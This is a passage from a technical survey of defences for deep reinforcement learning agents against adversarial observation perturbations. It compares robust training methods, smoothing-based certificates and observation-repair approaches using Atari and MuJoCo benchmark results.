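| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
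| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL also trained faster, in 17 hours compared with 35 for SA-DQN, including the ordinary training that comes first.

These scores overstate the agents' robustness because this version of PGD is designed only to change the agent's action, not to make it choose a harmful one. RADIAL's Freeway score even rose slightly under attack. In BankHeist at ε = 3/255, SA-DQN scored 1,213 points under PGD, but an SA-DQN agent scored 489 under the learned attack PA-AD at the same budget.

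The robot results have the same weakness. Here Oikarinen and colleagues used only the maximal action difference attack, which ignores the reward.

| Robot | Training method | No attack | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,635 | 1,283 | 670 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2,741 | 1,524 | 970 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
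| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,737 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

Zhang and colleagues had already shown how much lower an agent can score under a stronger attack. On Hopper at ε = 0.075, one of their SA-PPO agents scored 3,443 under the maximal action difference attack. They then trained a new critic for the frozen agent and used its gradients to find harmful observations. Combining this *robust Sarsa* attack with the first one reduced the same agent's score to 1,224. An ordinary PPO agent fell to 734, so the penalty still helped, but by much less than one would conclude from the weaker attack alone.

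### What the variants share

Andam and colleagues put SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR into one framework. They write J(π) for the expected discounted return and π_wc for the policy the agent in effect follows under the worst attack, and derive a bound on J(π) − J(π_wc) for each method. The one for RADIAL is

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + α′ · E[D_TV(π, π_wc)].

The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. The first term adds up the damage from choosing the attacked actions in the states that the agent visits without an attack. The second term covers the effect of wrong actions leading to other states. RADIAL's loss reduces only the first term and SA-PPO's penalty reduces only the second, which is a good reason to combine them.

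Their bound for WocaR is less informative. It has the form

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2α · E[D_TV(π, π_wc)],

where A_wc is the advantage if the worst attack continues afterwards. By a standard identity, which Andam and colleagues use in their own proofs, the first term is exactly −(J(π) − J(π_wc)). Moving it to the left and dividing by 2 gives back the bound for SA-PPO. The formula therefore doesn't explain why adding the penalty to WocaR helps, although their experiments show that it does.

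They also replace the fixed weight on the penalty with one that changes during training. The designer sets a tolerance η, say 20%, and the algorithm maximizes the ordinary return subject to

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ η · |J(π_k)|,

where π_k is the policy before the update. The weight λ rises when the estimated loss under attack exceeds this limit and falls when it is below it. RaC-SA estimates the loss with the SA-PPO bound and RaC-Radial with the RADIAL bound. A third version, RaC-Mono, is related to WocaR and requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

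This removes less hand-tuning than intended. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward of 1 per step, the return is 100, so η = 20% allows a loss of 20. Because the constant in the SA-PPO bound is 20,000, the algorithm would treat the limit as met only if the average distance were at most 0.001. The weight may therefore often climb to its maximum, which Andam and colleagues chose by trying four values. They also tried several learning rates for λ. Performance under attack can also depend heavily on the tolerance η. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial earned 4,680 under the robust Sarsa attack with η = 20% but only 888 with η = 10%.

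The evaluation is the most thorough in this section. It used 2,328 trained attackers for each pair of method and robot, and training them took about 1,380 processor hours per pair. The attackers were of three types: robust Sarsa, the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, and PA-AD. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under any of the three types. "SA" stands for the SA-PPO penalty, and the WocaR row uses only the worst-case term of its loss.

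| Training method | HalfCheetah: clean | attacked | Hopper: clean | attacked | Walker2d: clean | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
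| WocaR | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 3,147 | 1,151 | 4,800 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 2,782 | 1,157 | 4,434 | 1,603 |

Adding the SA penalty improved both RADIAL and WocaR on every robot, by more than 3,400 points on Walker2d. The evidence for the adaptive weight is weaker. RaC-SA did much better than SA on two robots but slightly worse on Hopper, and RaC-Radial did worse than RADIAL + SA on HalfCheetah.

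The figures describe the best agents rather than typical ones, because Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did badly in a first round of attacks and reported the best of the rest. The results also vary a lot between episodes. For example, the 4,644 for RaC-Radial on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,333. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents for each method on each robot and found that the typical SA-PPO agent also did better under attack than the typical PPO agent.

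### Distillation and noise in the weights

*Defensive distillation* is intended to smooth a network without measuring its sensitivity. A teacher network produces probabilities such as 0.7 for up, 0.2 for stay and 0.1 for down. A student network then learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of the single answer "up". Schott and colleagues explain that the hope is for the student's answers to change more gradually as the input changes.

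Carlini and Wagner's attacks defeated this defense on image classifiers in 2016, and Ilahi and colleagues cite them as evidence that it gives a false sense of robustness. This false sense comes from the *temperature*, the number by which the network divides its scores before turning them into probabilities. Training uses a high temperature, but the finished network uses a temperature of 1. Scores of 40 and 20 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 20, but at a temperature of 1 the second probability is about two in a billion. The gradient that FGSM needs is then so small that a computer may round it to zero. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by attacking the scores directly, which the temperature had not made harder to change.

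Distillation is more useful if the student's loss includes a robustness term. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a student policy without adversarial examples, using a loss with two terms. The first raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions, so that none of them has a probability close to that of the teacher's action. The second penalizes the gradient of the first term with respect to the observation. For the gaps of the two-input agents, a penalty on the squared gradient would be 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 for the first agent and 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2 for the second.

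A small gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that the network's output changes little across the whole perturbation budget. An interval bound covers the whole range, and Fischer and colleagues combined such bounds with a student network in 2019. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Fischer's agent scored 18.1 in Pong at ε = 1/255, against 21 for SA-DQN. The gap was much larger in BankHeist, where Fischer's agent scored 239 without an attack and 191 under one, while SA-DQN scored above 1,200 in both cases.

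A DQN agent normally explores by occasionally taking a random action. With *parameter-space noise*, it instead adds random numbers to its network's weights and uses the altered network to choose actions. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) compared the robustness of agents trained in these two ways. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018) then proposed the noise as a defense and tested it against white-box and black-box attacks on trained agents and against attacks during training.

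In the two-input example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight typically shifts the gap at (0.5, 0.3) by about 0.06. This flips the first agent's action about 20% of the time and the second agent's less than 1% of the time, so training with noise may favor policies with larger gaps. But the size of the shift depends on the inputs, not on the weights, so the noise does not directly discourage the large weights that an attacker exploits. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Oikarinen and colleagues included parameter noise in their comparisons, so their results don't show how it compares with SA-DQN or RADIAL.

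### Does lower sensitivity cost performance?

An agent that reacts less to its input may also react too little when the input should change its action. At (0.3, 0.4), the first two-input agent has a gap of −0.3 and moves down, while the more robust agent has a gap of 0.04 and moves up. If down is correct, the more robust agent chooses the wrong action because it is less sensitive to its input.

Some lost performance is unavoidable. If two states need different actions and every reading differs by no more than 2ε, an attacker can show the agent the same observation in both, and no amount of training will let the agent tell them apart. This rarely matters on Atari at ε = 1/255, because a moving ball changes the pixels by far more than two gray levels. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15, an attacker can make scaled readings that differ by up to 0.3 look identical.

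The results partly fit this explanation. Without an attack, RADIAL-DQN scored almost the same as an ordinary DQN in all four Atari games, while on HalfCheetah SA-PPO earned 25% less than PPO and RADIAL-PPO 15% less. But the penalty raised the clean return on Humanoid from 5,271 to at least 6,401, so it can also help an agent learn a difficult task.

Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar effect on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on both those levels and unseen ones. In CoinRun, RADIAL-PPO scored 7.12 on the training levels and ordinary PPO scored 8.31, but on unseen levels they were nearly equal, at 6.66 and 6.65. The same happened in FruitBot. Much of the gap on the training levels was probably due to RADIAL-PPO learning less about those particular levels. In Jumper, however, RADIAL-PPO also scored slightly lower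 on unseen levels, at 3.85 against 4.22.

Performance without attacks drops severely when the penalty is too strict. Raising RADIAL's margin from half to three quarters of the difference between Q-values cut the clean score in RoadRunner from 44,495 to 4,870. The agent also scored 4,870 under every attack. In Freeway, an alternative version of the loss produced an agent that scored 21.75 with and without attacks, and the bounds proved that none of its actions could change at ε = 1/255. Both agents are probably stable because their actions depend little on what the screen shows.

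A penalty for one type of change can also leave the agent worse at handling others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) varied the brightness, contrast and rotation of the image and added compression artifacts. Ordinary agents withstood these changes better than agents trained with SA-DQN's penalty or with RADIAL. Neither penalty covers such changes, because they can alter many pixels by much more than ε. Yet they are more likely to occur in camera images than a perturbation of one gray level.

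## Adding noise to obtain guarantees

Most of the evidence for attack training and sensitivity penalties comes from tests, and a stronger attacker can overturn those results. A *certificate* is a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Some certificates guarantee that a particular action cannot change, while others guarantee a minimum return for a whole episode. *Randomized smoothing* can provide both kinds by adding random noise to the agent's observations.

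### How noise limits an attack

Suppose the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number it reads. If an attacker shifts the observation slightly, most of the noisy inputs that result could also have come from the true observation. The attack therefore cannot change the probability of any outcome by much. An outcome that has probability p without an attack still has a probability of at least

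Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

under a perturbation of ℓ₂ length B. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The ℓ₂ length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing one reading by 0.03 and another by 0.04 gives a length of 0.05.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified image classifiers in this way in 2019. Their smoothed classifier gives the label that the original network picks most often over many noisy copies of the image. If the network picks that label with probability p, and p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than the *certified radius*

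R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer.

The two-input agent from the beginning moves up at (0.5, 0.3) because its gap, x₁ − 1.5·x₂, is 0.05. With σ = 0.05, it moves up on about 71% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.028, exactly the distance from (0.5, 0.3) to the nearest point where the gap is zero. For a linear agent, adding noise only measures a safety margin that already exists. In a deep network, it can also increase the margin, because a majority vote over noisy copies overrides small pockets of different actions like those Kos and Song found in their map.

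The method needs only the network's outputs, whereas interval bounds have to pass through every layer.

### Why an attacker who reacts needs a new proof

The proof for classifiers requires the attacker to choose a perturbation without knowing what noise will follow. Over an episode, however, the attacker can learn about earlier noise from the agent's actions. Suppose an attacker tries to make the Pong agent miss, but the noise cancels the perturbation. The attacker sees the paddle move the right way and can perturb the next frame more strongly. If the paddle had moved the wrong way, the attacker could have saved the rest of the budget. The classifier proof also requires the observations to follow the original Gaussian distribution with a shifted mean, but over a whole episode they no longer do, because later perturbations depend on earlier noise.

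Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the formula still holds. Their attacker knows all earlier states, actions and noisy observations, and has one budget B for the episode,

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δₜ is the perturbation at step t. The attacker can spend it all on the few steps that matter most.

The proof works backward from the end of the episode. With the earlier history fixed, only the combined length of the last two perturbations affects the worst case, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. Moving the budget of the last perturbation to the one before it therefore leaves the worst case unchanged. Repeating this step moves the whole budget to a single number in the first observation, where the attacker has no earlier noise to react to.

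In *policy smoothing*, the agent draws fresh noise at each step and acts on that one noisy observation. Suppose its return exceeds some threshold in 90% of episodes at σ = 0.2, and the attacker has a total budget of 0.2. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the return still exceeds the threshold with a probability of at least

Φ(1.28 − 0.2/0.2) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61.

Doubling the budget to 0.4 lowers the guarantee to 0.24. Doubling σ as well would restore it to 0.61, but only if the agent still succeeded in 90% of episodes with the extra noise.

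Applying the formula at every threshold gives a guarantee for the average return. If an agent scores at least 1 point with probability 0.9 and 2 points with probability 0.5, its average is 1.4. With B = σ, an attack cannot lower these probabilities below 0.61 and 0.16, so the average stays at least 0.77.

### What policy smoothing guaranteed in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested DQN agents on Pong, Freeway and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and a DDPG agent on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Each Pong game ended after one point, which usually took about 100 steps. They made the Atari games, Pong and Freeway, slightly random because an agent in a fully predictable game could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen.

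On Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average return of the smoothed agents was higher than the return of undefended agents under an actual attack of the same size. The attack concentrated its perturbations on steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return.

A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic or the attack too weak. Their attack averaged over 128 noise samples, while the agent acted on a single sample that the attacker could not predict.

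The certificate became useless for a full game of Pong to 21 points. In Pong, a lost point barely affects the next one, so the attacker has to keep perturbing the agent's observations to keep winning points. An attacker who needs a perturbation of length b to win one point needs about 4.6·b to win 21, because the total length grows with the square root of the number of points. Certifying the agent against that attack would take 4.6 times as much noise, but the agent's tolerance for noise does not grow with the length of the game. The guarantee must also hold in games where one early mistake ruins everything that follows. Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game that reaches the bound exactly, so a better guarantee would have to use knowledge of how the game works.

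### CROP: certifying actions and returns

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both actions and returns for agents that learn Q-values. The attacker has a separate ℓ₂ budget ε at every step.

For single actions, CROP averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled so that all possible values lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change within the radius

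r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(Q₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q₂)].

At σ = 0.2, averages of 0.8 and 0.4 give a radius of 0.11, while averages of 0.61 and 0.60 give only 0.003. In Pong, the radius rose and fell regularly as the ball traveled back and forth. The radius measures only the stability of an action, so a bad action can have a large radius.

If ε is smaller than the radius at every step of an episode in a deterministic game, no action changes and the return stays the same. When some actions can change, the CROP-LoRE method works out which actions are possible at each step, follows every resulting course of the game, and reports the lowest return. It then raises ε to the next value at which another action becomes possible, and searches again. This gives a bound on the return itself, but only for one starting state. The search can also grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million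 courses to check, unless many of them lead to the same states.

CROP-GRE avoids the search by running many whole episodes with noise, as policy smoothing does. For an episode of H steps, it guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the p′ quantile of the returns without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(−ε·√H / σ).

With ε = 0.01, H = 400 and σ = 0.2, p′ is 0.16. If 84% of the noisy episodes earned at least 50 points, the median under attack would be at least 50. CROP-GRE's bound on the average is much weaker. In this example it subtracts 80% of the range of possible returns, so an agent that averages 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 would be guaranteed an average of only 10.

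According to Wu, Li and colleagues, CROP-GRE does not cover an attacker who reacts to earlier noise. The policy smoothing theorem does cover such an attacker, for the median. An attacker limited to ε per step has a total budget of at most ε·√H over H steps, and the two formulas match when B = ε·√H.

Wu, Li and colleagues applied CROP to agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest certified radii at every noise level. On Pong, SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation did best. Some agents that scored the same under a PGD attack had very different certified returns. CROP-LoRE's bound on Freeway was often exact, since PGD lowered the return to that bound. On Pong, CROP-LoRE could guarantee a return above zero only for small attacks.

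### CARRL: the best guaranteed value, without noise

CARRL (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) gets its guarantee from bounds on the network's output, without adding noise. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL as considering every state within ε of the observation, since any of them could be the true one. It calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all these states and picks the action with the highest bound.

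Suppose moving up has a value between 0.3 and 1.1, depending on the true state, and moving down has a value between 0.5 and 0.7. If the observation is accurate, the values are 0.7 for up and 0.6 for down. An ordinary DQN moves up, while CARRL moves down because the lowest possible value is 0.5 for down and only 0.3 for up. CROP certifies that the agent will keep its action under attack, whereas CARRL may change the action to a safer one.

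CARRL needs no noisy copies, but its guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the return, which Kumar and colleagues point out is different from the reward the agent actually earns. The Q-values of an ordinary DQN are also calculated as if the agent will see the true state from the next step on, so they leave out the effect of repeated attacks, which WocaR is designed to estimate. Wu, Li and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few inputs.

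### Certificates for risk-averse agents

An average can hide rare disasters. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, found a lower bound on a smoothed policy's average return directly by optimization. Li and colleagues extended this approach to an objective that penalizes variation in the return X,

(1/β) · log E[exp(β·X)],

where a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. A policy that always earns 5 and one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability have the same average. At β = −0.2, the first still counts as 5, but the second counts as only 2.8.

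The method replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search. For an attacker whose changes add up to at most ε in absolute size (the ℓ₁ norm), the larger set contains everything that changes the probability of an outcome by no more than

2·Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

With ε = σ, this limit is 0.38, so an outcome with a probability of 0.9 would keep a probability of at least 0.52. This is lower than the 0.61 that the policy smoothing theorem guarantees against the same attacker. For ℓ₂ attacks, the method uses a tighter set.

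Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first state, although most attacks that matter for an agent perturb later states. This assumption does not weaken the guarantee, because both kinds of set depend only on how much an attack can change the probability of an outcome. The policy smoothing theorem shows that spreading the same ℓ₂ budget over later steps cannot change that probability by more than the worst single perturbation could.

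The experiments covered budgets between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.05 for Lunar Lander, 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for a machine that wears out and needs repair. Li and colleagues plot the certified values as curves without giving the numbers. Agents trained with risk aversion generally had higher guarantees than ordinary agents, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate measured only the average return. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

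The repair task suggests why. Repairing the machine early costs 2 and repairing it after a breakdown costs 5, so a risk-averse agent repairs it at a lower level of wear. An agent that repairs from wear level 5 upward will still repair a machine at level 8 if an attacker makes it look like level 6, while an agent that waits until level 7 will not. An agent that is too risk-averse wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

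### Training for a larger certified radius

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combined adversarial training with smoothing in a task where four agents have to reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid. Each agent sees the 5 by 5 squares around it, encoded as 75 numbers, and all four use the same policy. If an attack makes one agent take a wrong step, that agent can block the others.

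The first method, Adv-PPO, trains a policy on observations attacked using the gradients of a frozen ordinary policy. It adds SA-PPO's penalty and a penalty for reacting to random noise, and keeps the version of the policy that performs best under attack during training. The second method continues training that policy with MACER, a loss that penalizes the policy when its certified radius, estimated from four noisy copies of each observation, is below a target.

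The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals within 64 steps. The figures for agents under attack cover 21 settings of gradient attacks and sensor noise, and the last column gives the average certified ℓ₂ radius at σ = 0.10. "Afterwards" means that a second network was trained with the MACER loss to imitate the finished Adv-PPO policy.

| Training method | No attack | Average attacked | Worst attacked | Certified radius |
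|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO, MACER afterwards | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest radius was one of the worst at the task. Ahmed explains that the imitating network reached situations the original policy had never visited, where it had learned nothing useful. In the better version of MACER, the policy trains on situations from its own episodes.

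With MACER, the worst result rose from 59.2% to 77.5% but the radius hardly changed, so a larger safety margin may not explain the improvement. The second stage also gave the policy more training, a larger share of attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore. Ahmed reports no run with these changes but without MACER, so the effects cannot be separated.

Ahmed attributes PPO's score of 2.5% to a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20, yet the same policy scored 72.5% at that budget under ten-step PGD with five restarts. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, so this PGD attack probably did not find the worst perturbations. Unlike PA-AD, none of the attacks planned ahead.

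The certificate cannot replace stronger tests, because it applies to a smoothed version of the policy that Ahmed recommends, not to the policy itself. The smoothed version reaches only about 65% success without an attack. The certified radius of 0.141 is also small compared with the attacks. Changing all 75 numbers by 0.20 gives an ℓ₂ length of 1.73, about 12 times that radius.

### Attack size, noise and sample counts

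The same mismatch affects Atari games. The total budget of 0.2 in the policy smoothing example lets an attacker change one pixel, in one frame, by a fifth of the range from black to white. The same budget spread over all 7,056 pixels of that frame changes each by less than one gray level. An attack of one gray level on every pixel for 100 frames, like those used to test SA-DQN and RADIAL, has a total length of 3.3. Raising σ to 3.3 would bring the guarantee back to 0.61 only if the agent could still win 90% of the time under noise more than three times the difference between black and white.

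Like the penalties in SA-DQN and RADIAL, a certificate does not cover changes in brightness or rotation that exceed its budget. A certificate for observations also does not cover disturbed motor commands, an opponent's legal moves or poisoned training data. Poisoned training data requires its own provable defenses.

How much noise an agent can tolerate depends on the task. Wu, Li and colleagues could use σ up to 1.0 on Freeway, but on Pong most agents needed a value between 0.01 and 0.03. On Freeway, more noise steadily raised the guarantees of RADIAL and SA-DQN agents but barely helped ordinary agents, so smoothing works best on a policy already trained to be robust. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training, so the policy can learn to cope with it.

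Certificates also depend on sampling, because nobody knows the exact probability p. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate and allowed for sampling error at 95% confidence. With one of the error bounds they use, the guarantee of 0.61 falls to 0.58 with 10,000 episodes and to 0.39 with 100. For full Pong, 10,000 episodes take 11 to 13 hours on one graphics card, about as long as training the agent. After certification, policy smoothing adds almost no computation, since the agent needs only one noisy copy of the observation per step.

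CROP's action certificates need many noisy copies of the observation at every step, about 60,000 to separate two Q-values that differ by 1% of the possible range, at 95% confidence for each. The number of copies also limits the radius that a test can certify. Ahmed used 500 copies at 99.9% confidence, so even a policy that always chose the same action could not have a certified radius above 0.22 at σ = 0.10. Certifying a radius of 0.3 would take about 5,100 copies, and the policy would have to choose the same action on every one.

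## Repairing observations before the policy reads them

A defender can protect a trained policy without changing it by placing another model in front of it to estimate the true observation from the one received. If the estimate is accurate, the policy acts as it would without an attack.

### Detecting and denoising

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, protected simulated robots with two added networks, a detector and a denoiser. Both are *variational autoencoders*, which compress their input into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. An autoencoder trained on normal inputs rebuilds them well but does badly on unusual ones. These two also carry information from one step to the next, so they learn what a normal sequence of observations looks like. The method has five steps:

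1. Run the finished policy without an attack and record its observations. Xiong and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps for each of the three smaller robots and 20,000 each for Ant and Humanoid.
2. Train the detector to reproduce these recordings.
3. Perturb the recorded observations with two known attacks. This happens offline, so no robot has to move while under attack.
4. Train the denoiser to recover the original observations from both the perturbed and the unperturbed recordings. Its loss can include a penalty like SA-PPO's, but training changes only the denoiser's weights and leaves the policy's alone.
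5. In operation, let the detector reconstruct each new observation o as o′. If any reading differs by more than a threshold C, that is, if

maxᵢ |oᵢ − o′ᵢ| > C,

the policy receives the denoiser's estimate. Otherwise it receives o unchanged.

Suppose a joint angle reads 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and then 0.64. If the detector reconstructs the last value as 0.56, the difference is 0.08. That exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the detector raises an alarm and the policy receives an estimate near 0.56. If the reconstruction stayed the same, a false reading of 0.60 would go undetected because the difference would be only 0.04.

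Xiong and colleagues tested four attacks. The opposite attack moves the motor commands as far as possible from the ones the policy would have given. The Q-function attack searches for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. The optimal attack is the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, and the enchanting attack uses a planner to find a harmful sequence of actions. The researchers trained the denoiser only on the opposite and Q-function attacks. To limit the number of perturbations, the attackers intervened only when the policy's value estimate was low, for example when a robot was about to fall.

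The table gives the lowest average reward under any of the four attacks. The attack budget ε was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the others. ATLA is the adversarial training method that trains an attacker alongside the agent.

| Robot | TD3 alone | TD3 repaired | PPO alone | PPO repaired | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 2,219 | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | 187 | 4,005 | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 |
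| HalfCheetah | 1,017 | 8,174 | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 |
| Ant | −893 | 2,137 | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 420 | 4,042 | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 |

Repair helped in every case. Xiong and colleagues call the results comparable to ATLA's because repair did better in five of the ten comparisons. But four of those five involve TD3 agents, while ATLA trains PPO agents. Among the PPO agents, repair beat ATLA only on Hopper. Some of the advantage with TD3 probably comes from a better original policy, since the repaired TD3 agent earned 8,935 on HalfCheetah without an attack and ATLA earned 6,294. Still, repair can protect whichever policy is best, which is a real benefit.

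With repaired observations, the agents kept 91 to 100% of their clean reward. On clean input the detectors were right at least 95% of the time, which allows up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 steps. A false alarm does little harm if the denoiser returns nearly the same observation. When the opposite attack was used on the Hopper PPO agent, the detector missed almost no attacked observations. Its accuracy score implies that about 30% of its alarms were false, but the agent still earned a reward of 2,615.

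The tests with an attacker who knows about the defense are harder to interpret. These adaptive attacks changed the reward by −28% to +63% compared with the original attacks. An attacker who knows more can always reuse the original attack, so where the reward rose, the search for a stronger attack failed. Xiong and colleagues also describe the adaptive attack in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the attacker tries to reduce the detector's error, but in the appendix's formulas, the attacker pushes the detector's reconstruction away from the true observation, which tends to trigger the detector.

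The learned attacker does not depend on those formulas, because it trained against the complete system. It changed the reward by −16% to +17%. But it received only the current observation, not the two networks' memory, so a stronger attacker may exist.

### Why past observations help

The detector could question the reading of 0.64 only because it had seen the earlier ones. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, turn this idea into a rule. The agent keeps a set M of all the states it could be in. After each action and new observation õ, it updates the set to

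M_new = {states reachable from M by that action} ∩ B(õ),

where B(õ) contains every state that the attacker could have disguised as õ.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered squares, and an attacker can shift its position reading by up to 2. If the reading is 10, the robot is between 8 and 12. After it moves one square to the right, it must be between 9 and 13. If the next reading is 14, that reading alone would place the robot between 12 and 16, but only 12 and 13 fit both ranges. A robot that remembers the earlier range can therefore rule out being at a pit on square 15, which it could not do from the new reading alone.

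An agent with memory can beat the best memoryless policy in an SA-MDP. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) show this with a simplified three-state game in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. The agent starts in a state that the attacker cannot disguise, then alternates between a left room and a right room whatever it does. It earns 1 for pressing the button that matches the room it is in. If the attacker always shows the left room, a memoryless agent that presses "left" with probability p earns p in the left room and 1 − p in the right one, an average of 0.5 for any p. An agent with memory can ignore what the attacker shows, count its steps and earn 1 every time.

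Even when policies can use memory, an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 for memoryless policies only, and Kaplowitz and colleagues extend the proof to policies with memory, using the same example of an agent that can stay or move on. Always staying guarantees 100 in the second and third states but nothing in the first. To do better in the first state, the agent has to move on at some point after seeing a run of "first state" readings. An attacker can produce the same run while the agent is in the third state, so the agent moves on there too and loses part of the guaranteed 100.

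The attacker can also use memory. In another small game from Kaplowitz and colleagues, the agent chooses A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. It then has to pick the right action for the state. The attacker can disguise state 1 as 2, state 2 as 3 and state 3 as 1. After A, always reporting state 3 prevents the agent from telling the two states apart. After B, reporting state 3 would reveal state 2, because the attacker cannot disguise state 1 as 3. A memoryless attacker has to treat state 2 the same way in both cases, which lets the agent earn 0.25 on average. If both sides have memory, the agent earns 0.

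In a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent did better when both it and the attacker had memory than when neither did. The game lasted 12 decisions and had two possible starting screens, similar enough for the attacker to pass one off as the other. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attack, about 0.759 under attack when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 59% of the loss. Kaplowitz and colleagues had to add the uncertain start because, in the standard game, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal and the attack had no effect.

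The method calculates the best strategies to within a chosen error, but on randomly generated games, adding two steps multiplied the computing time by roughly 20 to 30. Larger tasks need approximations such as recurrent networks.

### The causal inference Q-network

Yang and colleagues' 2021 *causal inference Q-network* (CIQ) infers whether something has interfered with an observation but does not reconstruct it. During training, the program corrupts some observations, for example with noise, adversarial perturbations, or blank or frozen screens, and labels each observation as corrupted or clean. One part of the network learns to predict this label, while two others learn separate sets of Q-values for corrupted and clean observations. The labels are not available after training, so the agent uses its own prediction to choose which set to follow.

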